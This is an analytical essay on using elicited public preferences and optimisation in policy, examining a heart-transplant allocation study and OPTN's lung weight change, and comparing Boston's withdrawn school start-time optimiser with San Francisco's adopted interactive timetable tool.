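The new method assumes that a person values an outcome x, measured in six ways, by a weighted sum:

$$u(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{6}w_jx_j,\qquad w_j\ge0,\qquad \sum_j w_j=1.$$

Each $x_j$ is on a scale where higher is better. If the person prefers outcome A to outcome B, then

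$$\sum_j w_j\,(x^A_j-x^B_j)\ge 0,$$

and the program can discard any set of weights that breaks this inequality.

With two measures, life years and survival on the waiting list, the only unknown is w, the weight on life years. In this invented example, A is always better on life years and B on waiting-list survival.

| Question | A's lead on life years | B's lead on survival | Answer | Values of w still possible |
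|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | B | 0 to 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | A | 0.29 to 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | B | 0.29 to 0.43 |

In the first question, A is better if 0.3w is more than 0.4(1 − w), which means w is above 0.57. The person chose B, so the program discards those values. Its next question splits the remaining values near the middle, so either answer removes about half of them.

Six measures require more questions. For each of up to 30 questions, the program picks two outcomes that its current central estimate rates equally. If the answers do not determine the weights, the person ranks a small sample from a list of millions of possible outcomes. The program uses this ranking to rule out many of the other outcomes without further questions about them.

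Zilberstein and colleagues prove that, if people answer without mistakes, this second stage estimates the weights to within a distance of 0.05 after a limited number of questions on average. When they added large random errors to simulated answers, the distance stayed below 0.35, which was better than the leading alternative but far from 0.05.

Some restriction like the weighted sum is necessary. If people's preferences could take any form in which more of a good thing is never worse, the number of questions needed to learn them could grow exponentially with the number of goals. But a weighted sum cannot express a minimum, so it cannot represent the preferences of someone who cares about disadvantaged patients only until those patients receive hearts as often as everyone else.

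### Two possible transplant systems on a screen

Participants saw two outcomes side by side, in ordinary units. The published example includes these figures.

| Measure | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per donor | 9.7 | 10.4 |
| One-year survival of patients without a transplant | 53.5% | 67.4% |
| Patients who get a transplant within a year | 77.1% | 75.2% |
| Transplant rate in disadvantaged communities | 62.6% | 57.2% |
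| Transplant rate for biologically hard-to-match patients | 26.0% | 26.8% |
| Average miles per donor heart | 854 | 805 |

The screen also translated percentages into numbers of people and showed the differences. Under Option B, 692 fewer people would die each year, but 55 fewer people from disadvantaged communities would get a heart. Participants could choose A, B or "too close to call", and could explain their choice.

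The outcomes did not have to be achievable. This lets researchers reuse the weights if medicine or the supply of hearts changes, but it also meant people spent time on trade-offs no real policy offers. The options above differ by 14 percentage points in waiting-list survival, while the four policies the researchers later simulated differed by 0.3 percentage points.

### What 26 people wanted

The researchers sent the survey to members of academic communities, and 26 people completed it. They needed between 17 and 74 questions to finish, with an average of 39.8. Another 22 people quit after about eight questions on average, and the researchers excluded them.

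| Measure | Mean weight | Standard deviation | Range of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per donor | 0.37 | 0.17 | 5–22 years |
| Survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 0.20 | 50–100% |
| Transplant within a year | 0.12 | 0.09 | 40–100% |
| Hard-to-match patients | 0.10 | 0.16 | 20–80% |
| Disadvantaged communities | 0.09 | 0.08 | 20–80% |
| Miles per donor heart | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0–1,000 miles |

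Given the known ranges, these weights make one more life year per donor worth about as much as 4 percentage points of waiting-list survival. With the totals on the sample screen, preventing one death on the waiting list is worth about 18 life years. The researchers could show participants this trade-off and ask whether they accept it.

The difference between the 0.37 for life years and the 6% for good outcomes in OPTN's heart exercise may not come from the question asked, because the two groups of people were very different and so were the measures. Life years gained, like the UK's benefit score, subtracts survival without a transplant, so urgent patients can score well on it too. A fair comparison would randomly assign people from the same group to one kind of question or the other.

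Each participant answered ten more randomly chosen questions as a check on the weights. The weights inferred from a person's earlier answers correctly predicted the later ones 75.8% of the time, or 80.0% excluding "too close to call" answers. These figures rise to 91.2% and 93.6% if predictions that miss by no more than 0.1 in utility also count as correct.

The researchers also tested whether language models could predict answers better than the weighted sum by reading the explanations that 13 participants had supplied. The weighted sum predicted 82.3% of these participants' answers, and the best language-model method, which also saw the weights, predicted 79.2%. The difference is four answers out of 130, which is too small to show that the weighted sum is better, but the result gives no reason to replace it with a method that is harder to inspect.

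### Averaging people who disagree

Zilberstein and colleagues average the participants' weights. This is justified because the policy that maximises the mean utility also maximises the sum of everyone's utilities. Averaging treats everyone's preferences as equally strong, because it puts each person's weights on the same scale.

A mean can hide a minority with strong views. The weight on hard-to-match patients averaged 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.16. The same two figures would result if nine people gave it 0.05 and one gave it 0.55. If that one person were a patient whose antibodies ruled out most donors, a committee would want to know that before settling on 0.10.

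The mean also depends on who takes part. In the lung exercise, 44% of participants worked in transplant hospitals, so Alcorn also reports a version that counts six groups equally. The groups sometimes disagreed sharply. Staff at organ recovery organisations ranked prior living donors first, while every other group ranked them last or second to last. Counting the groups equally prevents the largest from dominating but gives each member of a small group more influence.

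Of the 26 participants in the heart study, fourteen had doctorates, sixteen were 35 or younger, and fifteen lived in the north-eastern United States. They were not a sample of patients, donors' families or clinicians, although clinical experts helped to choose the six measures and two of the researchers work in a heart surgery department. The study shows that people can answer this kind of question, but its weights do not justify changing who gets a heart.

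### The simulated policies

The researchers trained a policy to maximise the mean utility, using records from January to March 2019, and tested it on records from April to December. For the training months, a program given data on every later patient and donor computed the best allocation. The researchers then trained a neural network to imitate those choices without data on future patients and donors. The greedy policy in the table gives each heart to the patient with the largest predicted gain in life years.

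| | Current policy | Greedy | New policy | Best in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per donor | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| Survival on the waiting list | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Disadvantaged communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Hard-to-match patients | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Miles per donor heart | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
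| Utility | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Share of the hindsight utility | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The study's headline result, in the last row, uses the same utility that the new policy was trained to maximise. The current policy was never designed for it. As with the sepsis policies, a high score does not show that the objective is right.

The ratio also depends on where each scale starts. If the life-years scale started at 0 instead of 5, every trade-off would stay the same, but the current policy's ratio would rise from 0.66 to about 0.73. It is more reliable to compare how much of the gap between the current policy and the hindsight optimum each policy closes. The greedy policy closes 77% of it and the new policy closes 84%.

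The greedy policy does this well without using anyone's stated preferences. About nine tenths of the new policy's improvement over the current one comes from life years, which the greedy policy maximises directly. Using the elicited weights improves results for disadvantaged communities (66.2% against 60.8%) and hard-to-match patients (59.5% against 56.2%), but yields 0.11 fewer life years per donor. Many people would accept that trade-off. But the two policies differ in utility by only 0.011, and the participants' weights often failed to predict choices between options with much larger differences. The simplest check would be to show participants the columns of this table without their headings and ask which they prefer.

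The case against the current policy is stronger because it hardly depends on the weights. If the simulation is right, the new policy does better on five of the six measures, so anyone who does not care very much about distance should prefer it.

That is a large proviso, because the life years are predictions from statistical models, not observed survival. A policy that picks the patients with the highest predicted gains will tend to pick some whose gains the models overestimate, and a simulation that scores the policy with the same predictions will not show this. The models' data also ran to 2022, so they included the months used for the test. Maximising life years may well favour younger patients, the reverse of the problem with the UK's liver score, but none of the six measures records recipients' ages.

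Doctors would also respond to a new rule, but the simulation uses patients as they were in 2019. Some commenters on OPTN's heart plans believed that the present rules, which base urgency largely on the device supporting a patient's heart, had given too much priority to temporary devices. A rule that rewards predicted life years would give doctors different incentives.

### Longer journeys

Donor hearts travel 731 miles on average under the new policy, compared with 610 under the current one. Participants gave distance a weight of only 0.04, so the optimiser did little to keep journeys short. The participants may not have known that a heart can usually go without blood for only about four hours. *A Comprehensive Review of the 2018 United Network for Organ Sharing* notes that when the 2018 heart rules widened the sharing area, the average time without blood rose from 3.0 to 3.4 hours, which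 raised concerns about how long the hearts would last.

People may care about distance only because a long journey can damage the heart, delay surgery or cost a lot. If so, Zilberstein and colleagues' own argument suggests measuring those consequences instead of miles, for example by counting the hearts lost in transit. Journeys average only 322 miles under the hindsight optimum, which suggests that shorter journeys need not conflict with the other goals, although a real policy must allocate hearts without information about future donors.

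### The case for asking about patients

People may have reasons other than results for putting some patients first. For example, they may think society owes priority to someone who once donated a kidney, even if it saves no extra lives. In OPTN's heart exercise, prior donors and children together received 38% of the weight. None of the six outcome measures covers either group, and the simulation includes only adults. Participants can weigh only the listed measures, although researchers could add a transplant rate for prior donors.

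As an example of decision-level questions, Zilberstein and colleagues cite work by Freedman and colleagues (2020) on kidney exchange, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. Such questions are hard to avoid here. If two sets of swaps would produce the same number of transplants and the same expected years of life, the choice between them has to rest on something else, such as a view about which patient should come first.

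Points are also easier to explain than the output of a neural network trained to imitate the decisions that would have been best in hindsight, because a lung patient can see how many points came from urgency and how many from distance. Lack of explanation was one of the main complaints about the UK liver score.

OPTN's process is less focused on individual decisions than the objection implies, because the lung committee looked at simulated results before it fixed the weights. The committee judged those results through discussion, without first asking the public to weigh them. A committee could combine the two methods by asking people which outcomes they prefer, then searching for the point values that come closest to producing those outcomes. This would keep the score readable but probably reduce utility somewhat.

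### Would people give the same answers again?

Both methods depend on answers that reflect lasting preferences. In the heart study, one in five of the later answers that expressed a preference contradicted the weights inferred from answers the same person had given shortly before. Some of these people may have changed their minds or misread the table. Others may have had consistent preferences that do not fit a weighted sum. Repeating some questions would help to tell these two groups apart, but the researchers do not report doing so.

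Comments from the lung exercise suggest that the wording of the question affects how people answer. Participants considered survival for at least one year after a transplant, and one who favoured the sickest patients wrote that their vote would be different for longer-term outcomes. Another objected to choosing between urgency and survival at all, arguing that what counts is the difference between survival with and without a transplant. The score OPTN adopted uses survival over five years, so it gives weight to an outcome that participants were not asked about.

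Weights also do not carry over easily from one exercise to another. Survival after transplant received 19% of the weight for lungs and about 6% for hearts. A committee could not have used one figure in place of the other, though the difference is not evidence that anyone changed their mind, since the organs, the participants and the list of attributes all differed.

Researchers could easily test whether people's answers are stable by repeating five questions at the end of a session and again a month later, with the two options swapped. If people often changed their preferences, a committee should look for a policy that does well under a range of weights instead of relying on a single set of weights specified to two decimal places.

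### A pause for hearts and a change for lungs

Heart patients still wait under the old tiers. In July 2025 the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees OPTN, announced a pause in all new work on continuous distribution. HRSA's *Modernization in Action* (2025) says that OPTN should first deal with "allocation out of sequence", in which an organ goes to someone other than the next patient on the ranked list.

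According to minutes from OPTN (2025), members of the heart committee were deeply concerned that the data would go out of date and that experienced colleagues would leave before work resumed. They also noted that doctors had obtained over 60% of assignments to the most urgent adult status through exception requests, a sign that the present categories fit many patients badly. In September, the chair expected the pause to last months, up to about a year, according to further minutes from OPTN (2025). In October 2026, Zilberstein and colleagues still described continuous distribution as "under consideration" for hearts.

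Early results for lungs were good. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), a review, finds more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list under the new score, with no loss of short-term survival after surgery. But HRSA found that out-of-sequence allocation had risen since the score was introduced. In November 2025, OPTN's board used an emergency procedure to raise the weight on placement efficiency from 10% to 15% and reduce the other weights proportionally. The change took effect in May 2026.

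The change was larger than the five percentage points suggest, because the board also replaced the rating scale for distance. Under OPTN's published formulas, a patient loses these points compared with an otherwise identical patient 40 nautical miles from the donor.

| Distance from donor | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 400 nautical miles | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 nautical miles | 2.8 | 11.0 |

At 1,000 miles the penalty is almost four times as large. Suppose the nearby patient is in no danger of dying within the year. Under the old formula, the distant patient came first if their expected survival over that year was below about 217 days. Now it must be below about 81 days. A member of the public asked whether efficiency should count for 10% or 15% would have had little chance of foreseeing this, which is a good reason to show people results as well as weights.

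Several people who commented on the change in May 2026 wrote that the lung committee had unanimously opposed it. One, a transplant recipient, cited concerns that early modelling predicted more deaths among high-risk patients. Another said that allocation out of sequence had already fallen to its earlier level without the change. In a letter published by the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), patient groups asked why expert consensus and the available data had not counted for more. The emergency change expires in May 2027 unless the board adopts, amends or replaces it.

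## School start times in Boston and San Francisco: one plan withdrawn, one adopted

Boston's school district, like the US transplant network, surveyed the public before settling its goals. In 2017 it used an optimiser to plan new start times for its 125 schools, but so many families objected that it withdrew the plan about two weeks later. Some of the researchers who built the optimiser then worked in San Francisco, where officials explored thousands of timetables that cost little more than the cheapest one. The district adopted the timetable they chose.

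### Buses, sleep and working hours

One school bus can serve three schools if it drops children off at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30. If all three schools start at 8:30, the district needs three buses. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin report in *From School Buses to Start Times* (2019) that transport takes over a tenth of Boston's $1 billion school budget.

Start times also affect teenagers' sleep and parents' work. Teenagers' body clocks keep them awake late, so the American Academy of Pediatrics recommends that their schools start no earlier than 8:30. In Boston, 74% of high-school students started before 8:00. A third of elementary pupils finished after 4:00. According to *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017), parents complained that young children had to walk home in the dark.

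The old timetable also favoured better-off families. Elementary schools started later in richer neighbourhoods, with a correlation of 0.78 between household income and start time. Under a 1990 policy, groups of schools were supposed to rotate through three start times every five years, but the district never enforced it.

### How the Boston optimiser worked

Bertsimas and colleagues first built a program to plan bus routes. The best routes for one school can leave its buses badly placed for the next, so the program produces several sets of routes for each school. It then picks one set per school to keep the number of buses low across the district. The program's routes needed 530 buses, compared with 650 for Boston's hand-made routes. The district removed 50 buses in 2017, which saved almost $5 million a year.

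Planning full routes for every possible timetable would take far too long, so the researchers used a proxy for transport cost. Suppose a bus finishes trip R and could begin trip R′ after a gap of Δ minutes. The cost of that pair of trips is

$$c(R,R')=\begin{cases}-(1-\Delta/T) & \text{if one bus can run both trips and }\Delta<T,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where T is the longest gap at which linking the trips is still useful. If T is 30 minutes, a bus that can start its next trip at once scores −1, and one that has a 15-minute gap scores −0.5. Adding up these scores for two schools shows how well their start times fit together. A further term spreads start times across the morning.

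The full objective adds the other goals:

$$\min_{t}\ \sum_{\alpha}\eta_\alpha\sum_{S,S'}c^{\alpha}(S,t_S,S',t_{S'}).$$

Here $t_S$ is the start time of school S, each $c^\alpha$ measures one goal, and the weight $\eta_\alpha$ sets how much that goal counts. A goal can concern a single school, such as a later start for a high school, or a pair, such as keeping two large neighbouring high schools from finishing at the same time. The program repeatedly changes the times of a few schools while holding the rest fixed, until no such change improves the total.

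The district considered using parents' satisfaction as a goal. In its 2016 survey, parents and staff rated each possible start time from 1 to 7, and the researchers used the ratings to calculate an average score for any timetable. Most people favoured times between 8:00 and 8:30, but they disagreed widely even within a single school. Each extra point of satisfaction could also require dozens more buses. The district decided that the average meant little and turned to broader aims.

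The district's consultations suggested four objectives: more high-school students starting after 8:00, fewer elementary pupils finishing after 4:00, priority for schools with many special-education students, and transport savings to spend in classrooms. The district also wanted to meet these objectives equitably. The researchers explored tens of thousands of trade-offs, and the district picked one.

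### The announced timetable

The plan did very well on the two aims that are easiest to count. The researchers estimated that it would also have released up to $18 million for classrooms. The table includes some effects that the four aims did not mention. These come from WBUR (2017), a city councillor's figures in *5 questions*, and Karp, in *BPS Parent*, an opinion piece by the father of a disabled pupil.

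| | Old timetable | New timetable |
|---|---|---|
| High-school students starting before 8:00 | 74% | 6% |
| Elementary pupils finishing after 4:00 | 33% | 15% |
| Elementary schools starting at 7:15 | 6 | 29 |
| Schools with a new start time | – | 105 of 125 |
| Elementary schools moved by two hours or more | – | 17 |

The School Committee, which governs the district, unanimously approved the policy on 6 December 2017, and the district then released the times for each school. Almost 9,000 people signed a petition against the new times. GBH's *Parents Demand District Ditch Early Classes for Elementary Students* (2017) reports that more than 80 people signed up to complain at the committee's next meeting. One mother said that her daughter would have to wake at six and would be asleep by three in the afternoon. Another, a single parent of five, asked who would pay for after-school care when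 she already couldn't afford it.

The Boston branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, objected that parents of colour more often have low-wage jobs with fixed hours. These parents could not easily collect a child at 1:15 or 1:55, or pay someone else to do it. After-school care for two children at one YMCA already cost more than $700 a month, a third of the income of a family of four at the poverty line.

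On 22 December the superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew the timetable. In a letter published in full in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, he wrote that the timetable would have achieved the district's academic goal but caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended".

### Goals missing from the formula

Chang's letter suggests that officials had always intended to limit disruption, but the four aims did not include it. The model could have accounted for it, since Bertsimas and colleagues list a penalty for changing a school's current start time among the options they explored with the district. If the final objective contained such a penalty, its weight was too small to keep the start times of 17 elementary schools from shifting by two hours or more.

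The form of such a penalty matters as well as its weight. If the penalty is the number of hours by which each school moves, moving one school by two hours adds the same penalty as moving four schools by half an hour each. Squaring the hours gives the single large move a penalty of 4 and the four small moves a total penalty of 1. Michelle Wu, then president of the city council, instead wanted a hard limit of one hour on how far any school could move from one year to the next.

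The aim for elementary schools was also one-sided, because it counted pupils who finished after 4:00. Moving a school's finish from 4:10 to 3:10 therefore earned as much credit as moving it to 1:55. None of the four aims discouraged very early starts, and early starts help buses serve several schools. According to GBH, Chang and the committee acknowledged there was little research on how such early starts affect young children's education.

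Equity was one of the district's aims, but officials measured it in a way that hid a worse outcome for Black pupils. Chang told the meeting that 10% of white elementary pupils started before 8:00, compared with 31% of Black pupils and 27% of Latino pupils. Under the new timetable, just under half of each group would start that early, which would nearly close the gap but make Black pupils more likely to have an early start. Bertsimas and colleagues suggest defining an equity goal as the squared difference between two groups' averages, and this change would count as an improvement under that formula. It would have counted as a loss under an objective that protected the worst-off group, like the maximin rule for health workers' calls.

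The figures look better with older students included. In *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (The Regulatory Review, 2019), law professor Ellen Goodman reports that about 54% of students in each major racial group would have started between 8:00 and 9:00 under the plan. Under the old timetable, white students had the best start times, and 39% of them started in that hour.

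Goodman also describes families with children at different schools who faced as many as three bus schedules. The model applies penalties to pairs of schools, so it could have penalised awkward combinations of start times according to how many families used both schools. Bertsimas and colleagues do not list siblings' schedules among their goals.

The objective included a preference score for schools with many special-education students. Yet WBUR's *BPS Reschedules Start Times, Parents Push Back* (2017) describes parents at the Henderson school, which has many such students, asking why it would open much earlier when the district had promised exceptions for schools like theirs. The score's weight may have been too low, or the survey may have poorly reflected what these families needed.

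### Complaints about the process

Some objections were about how the district consulted and informed families, which no formula could have included. The consultation included 17 community meetings and reached about 10,000 people, but according to Goodman it did not show families how their own school's day might change. Karp writes that the parents' council for special education heard about the policy only two days before the announcement. Parents had said in the survey that they wanted start times between 8:00 and 9:00, and many felt that the district had asked for their views and then ignored them.

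Families also had no way to appeal. Goodman suggests a tool that would show how changing one school's start time affects the rest of the system. The district had not asked for such a tool in the competition the researchers won, so the researchers had no reason to build it.

A better objective might have made these complaints less heated, because fewer families would have faced a large change. But parents can reasonably object to how officials reached a decision even when the decision suits their family.

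### The designers' side

Joi Ito, then at MIT, co-signed a newspaper article that appeared on the day of the withdrawal and criticised the city's process. He partly changed his mind after meeting the designers. Ito (2018), in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, recalls that they showed him a photograph of the protesters, nearly all of them white, in a district where about 15% of pupils are white. The designers had known from the surveys that some families at every school would be unhappy, but they had not expected such a strong reaction. They could have added limits to rule out the most extreme cases, such as a school day ending at 1:30.

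Ito came to believe that most people would have preferred the new timetable if they had understood what it was for. Bertsimas similarly told K-12 Dive that parents find it hard to see the big picture when a change hurts their own children.

Protesters are a biased sample of families. Families who lose a convenient start time have more reason to attend a meeting than families who gain one, and the teachers' union noted that many families had welcomed later high-school starts. The size of a protest is therefore weak evidence of how much weight a goal deserves.

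White parents, civil rights groups and city councillors had different interests, but they all objected to large, sudden changes to young children's school hours. When people who disagree about much else make the same complaint, the objective is probably missing a goal. Officials can check by adding that goal and running the optimiser again. Bertsimas and colleagues write that they could model the families' "legitimate concerns" in this way. Goodman expects that a more stable timetable would have been less equitable, because the old start times were unequal.

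### San Francisco's thousands of timetables

In December 2020, San Francisco's school district asked Delarue for help with its own timetable. A new state law required high schools to start no earlier than 8:30 and middle schools no earlier than 8:00. *Optimization for School Schedules*, an account from UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue now works, describes what the researchers did differently.

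They began by replacing Boston's estimate of transport costs with a simpler one, so the program could produce a timetable in tens of seconds, whereas Boston's had taken 30 minutes. They then used it to find a few thousand timetables that would not greatly increase the cost of buses. They put these into a Google spreadsheet, where officials could tick boxes to add constraints and see the best timetables that remained. If officials disliked something in the results, they could add another constraint and try again.

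INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) reports that San Francisco officials could see how each choice affected transport costs, community preferences and disruption to existing routines. Boston's four aims had left out disruption.

Delarue, Lian and Martin argue in *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* that the main benefit came from making officials and researchers less dependent on each other. Officials cannot solve the optimisation problem themselves, and the researchers who can solve it rely on officials to tell them what the schools need. If every new idea has to wait for a meeting and another run by the researchers, officials can try only a few. A tool that officials can use alone removes this wait, and the researchers consider that more valuable than making either team faster.

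By April 2021 the district had chosen start times of 7:50, 8:40 and 9:30. Many neighbouring elementary schools now finish at the same time so that their teachers can train together, a benefit unrelated to buses or sleep.

### Choosing among twenty good timetables

Suppose the cheapest timetable for a small district costs $30 million a year, and twenty timetables cost no more than 1% above that. In symbols, they are the timetables x for which

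$$C(x)\le(1+\varepsilon)\,C^{*},\qquad \varepsilon=0.01,$$

where C(x) is the cost of timetable x and C* is the lowest possible cost. Here are three of them, with what an official notices on reading each one.

| Timetable | Yearly cost | What the official notices |
|---|---|---|
| A | $30.0 million | Two schools that share a music teacher have the same morning hours |
| B | $30.1 million | Pupils at one school finish an hour before the nearby library opens |
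| C | $30.2 million | Neither problem |

An ordinary optimiser would return only A. An official who can see all three will probably choose C and accept an extra cost of $200,000, or 0.7%. Nobody had to think of the music teacher in advance or put a dollar value on a shared lesson. The 1% limit also caps how much the official can add to the cost for unwritten reasons, much as the guaranteed minimum protected population coverage in Ethiopia.

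The number of alternatives matters a lot. If 15% of timetables meet some unwritten requirement, the cheapest one has a 15% chance of meeting it. If the twenty timetables are unrelated, the chance that at least one meets it is 1 − 0.85²⁰, or about 96%. But if all twenty are copies of A with one school moved by ten minutes, the chance may be barely above 15%. This is why Lian's talk on the project, also called *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, includes a method for generating diverse solutions as well as a fast algorithm.

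A list of near-optimal timetables cannot make up for a seriously incomplete objective. In Boston, the routing program needed 530 buses with the old start times, about 18% more than the 450 it needed with the best new ones. A planner who looked only at timetables within 1% of the lowest bus cost would not have seen the option of keeping every school's start time, and might not have seen any with only small changes.

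Officials' unwritten reasons for choosing a timetable can also be bad ones. Bertsimas and colleagues warned that when districts change start times school by school, the most vocal and best-connected schools may benefit. They hoped an agreed formula would protect decisions from special interests. An official choosing among twenty timetables could quietly favour a friend's school, so a district should at least record which options officials rejected and why.

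### Savings and reception

The district forecast savings of about $3 million a year when it announced the plan (SFUSD, 2021). The researchers later put them at nearly $5.5 million. The new timetable took effect in August 2021, and SFUSD's website, which carries material for the 2026–27 school year, still lists the same three start times.

In spring 2022 the district surveyed families and staff at its elementary and K-8 schools. INFORMS reports that a majority approved of the changes. Georgia Tech's *Surprise?* (2023), a student's analysis of 6,304 responses, puts average satisfaction at 3.26 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral.

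| Start time the parent received | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| First choice | 4.09 |
| Second choice | 2.73 |
| Third choice | 1.84 |

If these three groups cover everyone who answered, an overall average of 3.26 means between 39% and 63% of respondents received their first choice. Much of the approval may therefore come from people who got the time they wanted. Satisfaction also varied by race, from 2.90 among American Indian and Alaskan Native families to 3.68 among Pacific Islander families.

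Satisfaction was 0.031 points lower for each minute later that a school's start time had moved. If that rate held throughout, a 50-minute delay would lower satisfaction by about 1.5 points. Parents in Boston had protested against earlier starts, so a move in either direction can upset families with young children.

INFORMS puts the survey's size at nearly 28,000 people. If that is the number invited, under a quarter responded. The student found that reweighting the answers to match the district's population barely changed the average, but reweighting cannot correct for satisfied people being more or less likely to reply than dissatisfied people.

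### What two cities can show about a tool

The San Francisco researchers believe their approach helped the district succeed where Boston had failed. The two cities differed in other ways that could explain the result.

| | Boston | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the change | The district's own policy | A state law |
| Schools keeping their start time | 20 of 125 | 48 of 127 |
| Largest changes | 17 elementary schools by two hours or more | 15 schools by an hour or more |
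| Earliest start | 7:15 | 7:50 |
| Notice before the first day | About nine months | Under three months |
| Schools before the change | Open as usual | Returning from online lessons |

San Francisco's families had less notice than Boston's, so short notice alone cannot explain why Boston's plan failed. The other differences all made adoption easier in San Francisco. Its officials could point to a legal requirement, and many families had not followed their old morning routine for over a year.

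San Francisco's smaller changes are harder to interpret. They are part of the tool's effect if officials chose a milder timetable because the tool showed them the disruption, but they are a separate explanation if the city's old start times needed less adjustment. A record of the timetables that officials considered and rejected would help to settle this.

Boston's officials saw a curve of satisfaction against cost and compared several scenarios before choosing one. San Francisco's officials, by contrast, could explore scenarios quickly by themselves and see the disruption each would cause. Nobody has separated the effect of the interface from the effect of adding the missing goal.

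It is also unclear how much parents took part. UVA Darden and INFORMS describe policymakers and district leaders using the spreadsheet, and the large survey came after the new times had begun. A later account, *Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026), includes parents and principals among the users of the interactive tools.

Later projects have extended the idea to other school decisions. *Optimization Meets Participation* describes work on school zones in which people revise their preferences after reacting to feasible maps, because they struggle to state those preferences beforehand. In *A community-driven optimization framework for redrawing school attendance boundaries*, Gillani (2025) finds plans that improve on several goals at once, but reports that officials still have trouble building the political will to adopt them.

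Drossman and colleagues tested whether repeated exchanges help. They reduced San Francisco's problem to ten schools and three start times, which still gives 59,049 possible timetables. One language model played a stakeholder, such as a principal, with a hidden formula for its preferences. Another ran the optimiser and proposed timetables. Over nearly 3,500 conversations, the pair found the stakeholder's best timetable 65% of the time when they could go back and forth, and 17% of the time in a single exchange, even when the stakeholder tried to explain everything at the start.

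This comparison avoids the differences between the two cities, and it suggests that principals convey their preferences better by reacting to proposals than by describing what they want once. But the simulated principals had complete preferences before the conversation began. A real principal may not realise that sharing a music teacher with another school matters until a timetable puts both schools' lessons at the same hour.
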